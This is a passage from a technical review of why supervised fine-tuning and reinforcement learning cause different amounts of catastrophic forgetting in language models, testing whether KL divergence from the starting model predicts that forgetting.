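Chen and colleagues also measured drops of 3 to 35 points after SFT on the starting model's own answers. These are harder to explain, because the answers already reflect the model's own preferences and training on them should cause no drift. The reason may be that this argument holds on average over many answers, while training uses only a few. If a question has one saved answer, which starts with "Observe", that word opens 100% of the training answers for that question, and every further pass pushes the model towards that exact text. With eight answers, the observed share of a word that the model uses half the time would typically be off by about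 18 points, compared with 50 for a single answer. Discarding wrong answers can also create a preference for whatever wording accompanies right ones.

If this is right, refreshing the answers and collecting more of them help for the same reason: both keep the model from fitting the quirks of a few answers. No one has yet tested this directly, for example by running SFT on one, eight or 64 of the starting model's own answers to each question and measuring how much performance drops on other tasks.

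## Whether distance from the starting model explains the losses

Models forgot little when SFT trained them on answers much like those they already wrote. Shenfeld and colleagues propose a general rule that would explain this: the further training moves a model's answers from the starting model's, the more the model forgets, whatever the training method. If so, RL usually causes less forgetting because it usually moves a model's answers less, and it should cause as much forgetting as SFT whenever it moves them as far.

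A language model has too many old tasks for a developer to measure this distance on all of them. The rule therefore uses the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model on the new task's questions, which the developer already has. It is a bold claim that divergence on these questions predicts forgetting on others.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ model), penalises a model for leaving out answers that the reference gives, while reverse KL, KL(model ‖ reference), penalises it for adding answers that the reference lacks.

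To measure how far a model has moved, researchers use the starting model as the reference. Shenfeld and colleagues' rule uses forward KL in this sense, KL(start ‖ trained). To describe what a training method aims at, they use the ideal answers to the task as the reference. SFT reduces forward KL from that ideal, because its examples are samples of the ideal answers. RL with a KL penalty of weight β reduces reverse KL, as Chen and colleagues show by rearranging its objective:

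average reward − β · KL(model ‖ start) = −β · KL(model ‖ ideal) + constant

Here the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(reward / β). With β = 0.05, the value used, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e^20, or about 485 million. Unless the starting model is almost never right, the ideal model is essentially the starting model with its wrong answers removed. It gives only answers that the starting model could have written.

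### A network that learned odd from even

It was impractical to run RL on a language model to the end hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the rule on a small three-layer network that classifies pictures. They first trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. Any label that matched the digit in being odd or even counted as right, so a picture of a 6 could have the label 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. This imitates a language task with many right answers. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

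The RL runs used GRPO and rewarded any label with the correct parity. The SFT runs used two arbitrary sets of correct labels. One labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and the other used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Different learning rates and copies of the model saved during training gave about 500 results for each method.

Suppose the starting network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.2 for a picture of a 6. All five labels earn the reward, so RL puts no pressure on these probabilities to change. SFT with the first set of labels might end with a probability of 0.96 for 0 and 0.01 for each of the other four. Both networks always give the 6 an even label, but KL(start ‖ trained) is zero for the RL network and about 2.1 for the SFT network.

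In a plot of forgetting against this divergence, the results for SFT and RL fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two sets of SFT labels gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their results fell on the same curve.

The researchers then worked out how to choose labels that are always correct and keep the network as close as possible to its start. They sampled correct labels in proportion to the probabilities the starting network gives them. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did, while SFT on labels from a network already trained with RL forgot as much as RL. In this experiment, the training method affected forgetting only through the answers it led the network to give.

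They also checked how well other measures of change predicted forgetting in the digit experiment.

| Measure of change from the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(start ‖ trained) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(trained ‖ start) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, scaled by each weight's importance to the old task | 0.58 |
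| Squared distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activity, squared | 0.55 |
| Change in internal activity, absolute | 0.52 |
| Weight change, absolute | 0.34 |

The direction of the KL divergence made little difference here. The total movement of the weights was a poor predictor of forgetting, and it doesn't show which weights moved. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that protecting the weights that had moved most improved retention a great deal, while protecting randomly chosen weights did not.

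### A weaker fit in language models

In their language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues found the same relation with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of the divergence and the accuracy.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on their two smallest models and found a weaker relation. They estimated KL(start ‖ trained) from 100 examples and compared it with the drop on other tasks. Each cell below gives the divergence, then the drop in points.

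| Starting model | Target task | SFT, larger model's answers | SFT, starting model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 61.1 / 26.2 | 52.4 / 6.9 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 48.4 / 28.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 796.7 / 25.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 47.8 / 6.2 | 25.0 / 3.0 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 9.2 / 11.9 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
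| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 846.6 / 29.5 | 896.1 / 19.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

The correlation between divergence and loss across the 18 results is 0.52. Its square, 0.27, is the nearest equivalent of the R² of 0.71, although the 0.71 comes from fitting a curve and the 0.27 from a straight line. The correlation is low partly because divergences on Countdown are often more than ten times those on the other tasks. This is probably because divergence is summed over every token and Countdown answers are long. GRPO on Countdown moved the Llama model further than SFT did on MMLU (70.6 against 48.4), yet the GRPO model forgot nothing while the SFT model lost 28.9 points. Taking the logarithm of the divergence reduces the influence of the Countdown figures and raises the correlation to about 0.62.

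Within each row, GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop, as the rule predicts. But between the two kinds of SFT, the larger divergence went with the larger drop in only two of the six rows, both on IFEval. On MMLU, for example, the Llama model lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39.3 but only 28.9 at 48.4. Across the 12 SFT results alone, the correlation is about 0.37. Much of the overall fit therefore comes from the wide gap between RL and SFT, which any measure that separates the two methods would also capture.

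*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds some support. It tracked the same divergence while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, and found it largest for SFT and much smaller for GRPO. The paper's own method, Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), also stayed close to the starting model, even though half of its training answers came from experts or a larger model. Like GRPO, GFT gives each answer an advantage by scoring it against the others in its group. It also multiplies the push on each token by the token's probability, which weakens the push on improbable tokens. If a teacher uses a word that the model gives a probability of 0.05, SFT pushes the word's raw score up by 0.95, while GFT pushes it up by about 0.05 before applying the answer's advantage.

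A 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 5.9 points with SFT and 0.4 with GRPO on three tests outside the training set, and gained 0.3 with GFT. This order agrees with the rule, and the GFT result suggests that a model can stay close to its starting point without training only on its own answers. But Gan and colleagues measured divergence on one model and forgetting on another. Two of the three tests were also math word problems, which are close to the target task.

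### A larger divergence with less forgetting

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports an exception. After training on science questions, the RL model kept more of its prior abilities than the SFT model, even though its outputs had diverged further from the starting model's.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the network's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the word the model is writing. To find the heads that a model relied on for chemistry questions, they replaced each head's activity with its activity on a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed to fit that question. They call this set of heads a circuit. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads. The SFT model's had about 265, which included 52% of the original ones, and the RL model's had about 296, which included 68% of them. In the runs that learned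 the target task best, after two passes over the data, the RL model's circuit included 72.5% of the original heads and the SFT model's included 59.0%.

This suggests that a model's answers can change a good deal while the machinery behind them stays largely in place. Several features of the study weaken it as a test of the rule, however:

- It gives no values for the divergence, so the size of the difference is unknown.
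- It measured divergence on the old tasks' questions, whereas the rule concerns the new task's.
- RL started from the SFT model, not the original one, so the RL model's divergence includes whatever SFT had already caused.
- It gives no figure for how far two searches for the circuit of the same model would agree, which makes an overlap of 68% hard to judge.

A large divergence on old questions doesn't have to mean a loss, since a model can word its answers differently and still be right.

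### Why RL tends to stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues support their experiments with a proof. They treat RL as repeating two steps, keeping the model's right answers and then fitting the model to them, and prove that this leads to the always-right model with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. For example, suppose the starting model gives one right answer, A, a probability of 0.3, another right answer, B, a probability of 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.6. If a developer samples from this model and keeps only the right answers, three-quarters of them will be A and one quarter B. A model that answers in these proportions has a reverse KL of −log 0.4, or about 0.92, from the starting model, the smallest of any always-right model.

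The proof assumes that the fit in each round is exact, or that the errors shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. It also assumes that the set of models the network can represent has a simple geometric shape, which the researchers acknowledge is not generally true of neural networks.

The first assumption matters too, because an ordinary RL update doesn't fit the kept answers exactly. In a simple model with one raw score per answer, the update changes each score by the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. In the example, the first update raises A's score by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A's lead over B grows although both are right, so the model ends up further from its start than necessary. This is a mild form of the concentration on one strategy that Huang and colleagues describe, and it may partly explain why SFT on ideal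 labels forgot less than RL in the digit experiment.

### Bell curves with one peak and with two

The proof covers only the new task, but Chen and colleagues' bell-curve simulation illustrates what happens to old abilities. In its ideal distribution, an old peak at −3.0 represents prior abilities and holds 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5 represents the target task and holds the other 25%. Training stopped once the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 on a scale where 1 means full coverage. The SFT-like procedure trained on samples from the new peak, and the RL-like procedure trained on samples from the model itself.

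When the model was a single bell curve, the RL-like procedure forgot more (0.70 against 0.64). One curve can't cover both peaks well. Forward KL heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to the samples it trains on, so the curve stretches towards the new peak but keeps some of its probability near the old one. Reverse KL penalises probability in the empty space between the peaks, so the curve moves more completely to the new peak.

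The researchers then gave the model two curves, one near the old peak and one at 0.5, three units short of the new peak. The RL-like procedure moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first largely unchanged. The SFT-like procedure stretched the second curve, then moved probability from the first to cover the new region, and the model lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old region. With a lower learning rate, the SFT-like procedure did not reach the new peak.

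This advantage for RL depended on the distance the second curve had to travel. When Chen and colleagues increased it from three units to between four and six, the RL-like procedure began to lose the old region as well. The simulation doesn't show what distance would have this effect on a language model, because its units have no equivalent in a language model.

### What the formal results assume

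Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-peak simulation into theorems. Their model already has both curves exactly right and has only to learn β, the share of its probability that belongs to the old curve. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) If SFT trains only on samples of the new behaviour and the two curves don't overlap, its loss is

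KL(new ‖ model) = log( 1 / (1 − β) )

The SFT loss is 1.39 when the old share, β, is 0.75, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and zero only when β is zero. SFT therefore keeps reducing β to zero, even though the model has no more to learn about the new behaviour.

A little overlap does not prevent this. The push on β depends on the gap between β and the share of new samples that the model would attribute to the old curve, and that share is at most

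½ · √( β / (1 − β) ) · e^(−δ² / 8)

where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. With β at 0.75 and peaks 6.5 standard deviations apart, it is no more than 0.4%.

The RL-like objective is lowest when the old share equals the ideal share, so the old behaviour survives. Training could still damage the old curve by shifting its centre, but the pull on the centre also shrinks exponentially with distance.

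These theorems don't compare the two methods on equal terms, because the RL-like objective's target includes the old behaviour and SFT's includes only the new. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that if a tenth of SFT's examples show the old behaviour, SFT ends with an old share of exactly one tenth. So with the right mixture of examples, SFT would retain as much as the RL-like objective does. The theorems show that a model keeps what its training target contains, and in RL the KL penalty puts the old behaviour into the target.

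They also identify an RL method, TTT-Discover, that can make a model forget completely. It trains the model on a single hard problem, gives high-reward answers extra weight, and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to the starting model. If the penalty is too weak, all the probability can move to the behaviour with the higher reward.

Even a well-chosen RL objective can fail in practice once the old behaviour has become rare. If the old share has fallen to 1%, a batch of 64 samples from the model contains no old behaviour 53% of the time, so that update has no examples that could reinforce it. If saved examples of the old behaviour make up a tenth of the batch on average, the chance of a batch without any old behaviour falls below 0.1%. RL can weight the saved examples to cancel out their extra frequency, so adding them doesn't change the objective.

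The simulations and theorems use probabilities that don't depend on a question, so any probability the new behaviour gains must come from the old. A language model has a separate distribution over answers for each question, so learning chemistry can affect its history answers only through the weights the two subjects share. The bell curves therefore better represent a model that loses one way of answering the same question, such as declining to answer or using a second method, than a model that learns chemistry and forgets history.

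### Exceptions that fit the rule

In several of the cases where RL did unusual damage, it also seems to have moved the model unusually far from its starting point. Turning GPT-3 into an assistant, for example, changed its answers to almost every kind of request. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing the KL penalty clearly mattered only for the Llama models trained on IFEval, where RL also caused the most forgetting.

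Runs that collapse because of stale samples or rounding also fit the rule, since a model whose accuracy on the target task has fallen to zero must have moved far from one that could do the task. But the divergence between successive versions of a model gave no early sign of a collapse caused by rounding. To use the rule as a warning, a developer has to compare the current model with the starting model, because many small steps can add up to a large distance.

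The evidence is mixed for models that learned several tasks in turn. A KL penalty that limited the distance on the current task's questions removed only about 40% of the loss in Luo and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model.

OpenAI's experiment with a larger penalty fits the rule less well, because keeping the smallest model close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts did not fully restore its reading scores. Distance measured on the new task may therefore not reflect changes in older abilities, especially those that have little in common with the new task's questions.

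The SFT results fit the distance explanation better. SFT on refreshed answers and SFT on answers from an RL run both use text that the model was already likely to write, and both caused little forgetting. But copying a teacher's style can produce a large divergence whether or not it damages anything else, which may help explain why ranking the two kinds of SFT by divergence worked so poorly.

### Losses that distance can't account for

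The loss of refusals is different because the reward requires it. Before training, Wei and colleagues' Llama model answered 32.1% of factual questions correctly, answered 53.1% wrongly and declined the other 14.8%. With a right-or-wrong reward, the closest model that always earns the reward keeps only the correct answers. Its reverse KL from the starting model is −log 0.321, or about 1.14, whether the other 67.9% were wrong answers, refusals or a mixture. Staying close to the starting model doesn't preserve refusals as long as the reward counts them as mistakes. SFT on ideal labels would remove them too.

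A KL penalty could preserve some refusals, but only by preserving some wrong answers too. With a penalty, the ideal model multiplies the weight of each correct answer by the same factor and keeps all other responses in their original proportions, so the ratio of refusals to wrong answers stays at 14.8 to 53.1 however strong the penalty is.

Another limit is that a single divergence figure for the training tasks can't predict both a collapse in one ability and a small change in another. RL with reasoning made Yin and colleagues' model invent missing tools almost every time, yet barely lowered its IFEval score. The training tasks also always supplied the necessary tools, so divergence on them doesn't directly measure what the model does when tools are missing.

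A KL penalty should limit overconfidence more easily. Much of the rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues saw did not increase reward, so the penalty could discourage it with little loss of accuracy.

Finally, some losses occur without training. Llama 3 8B followed fewer instructions when prompted to reason first, even though its weights had not changed and its distance from the starting model was zero. RL that teaches a model to reason at length could cause the same kind of loss.
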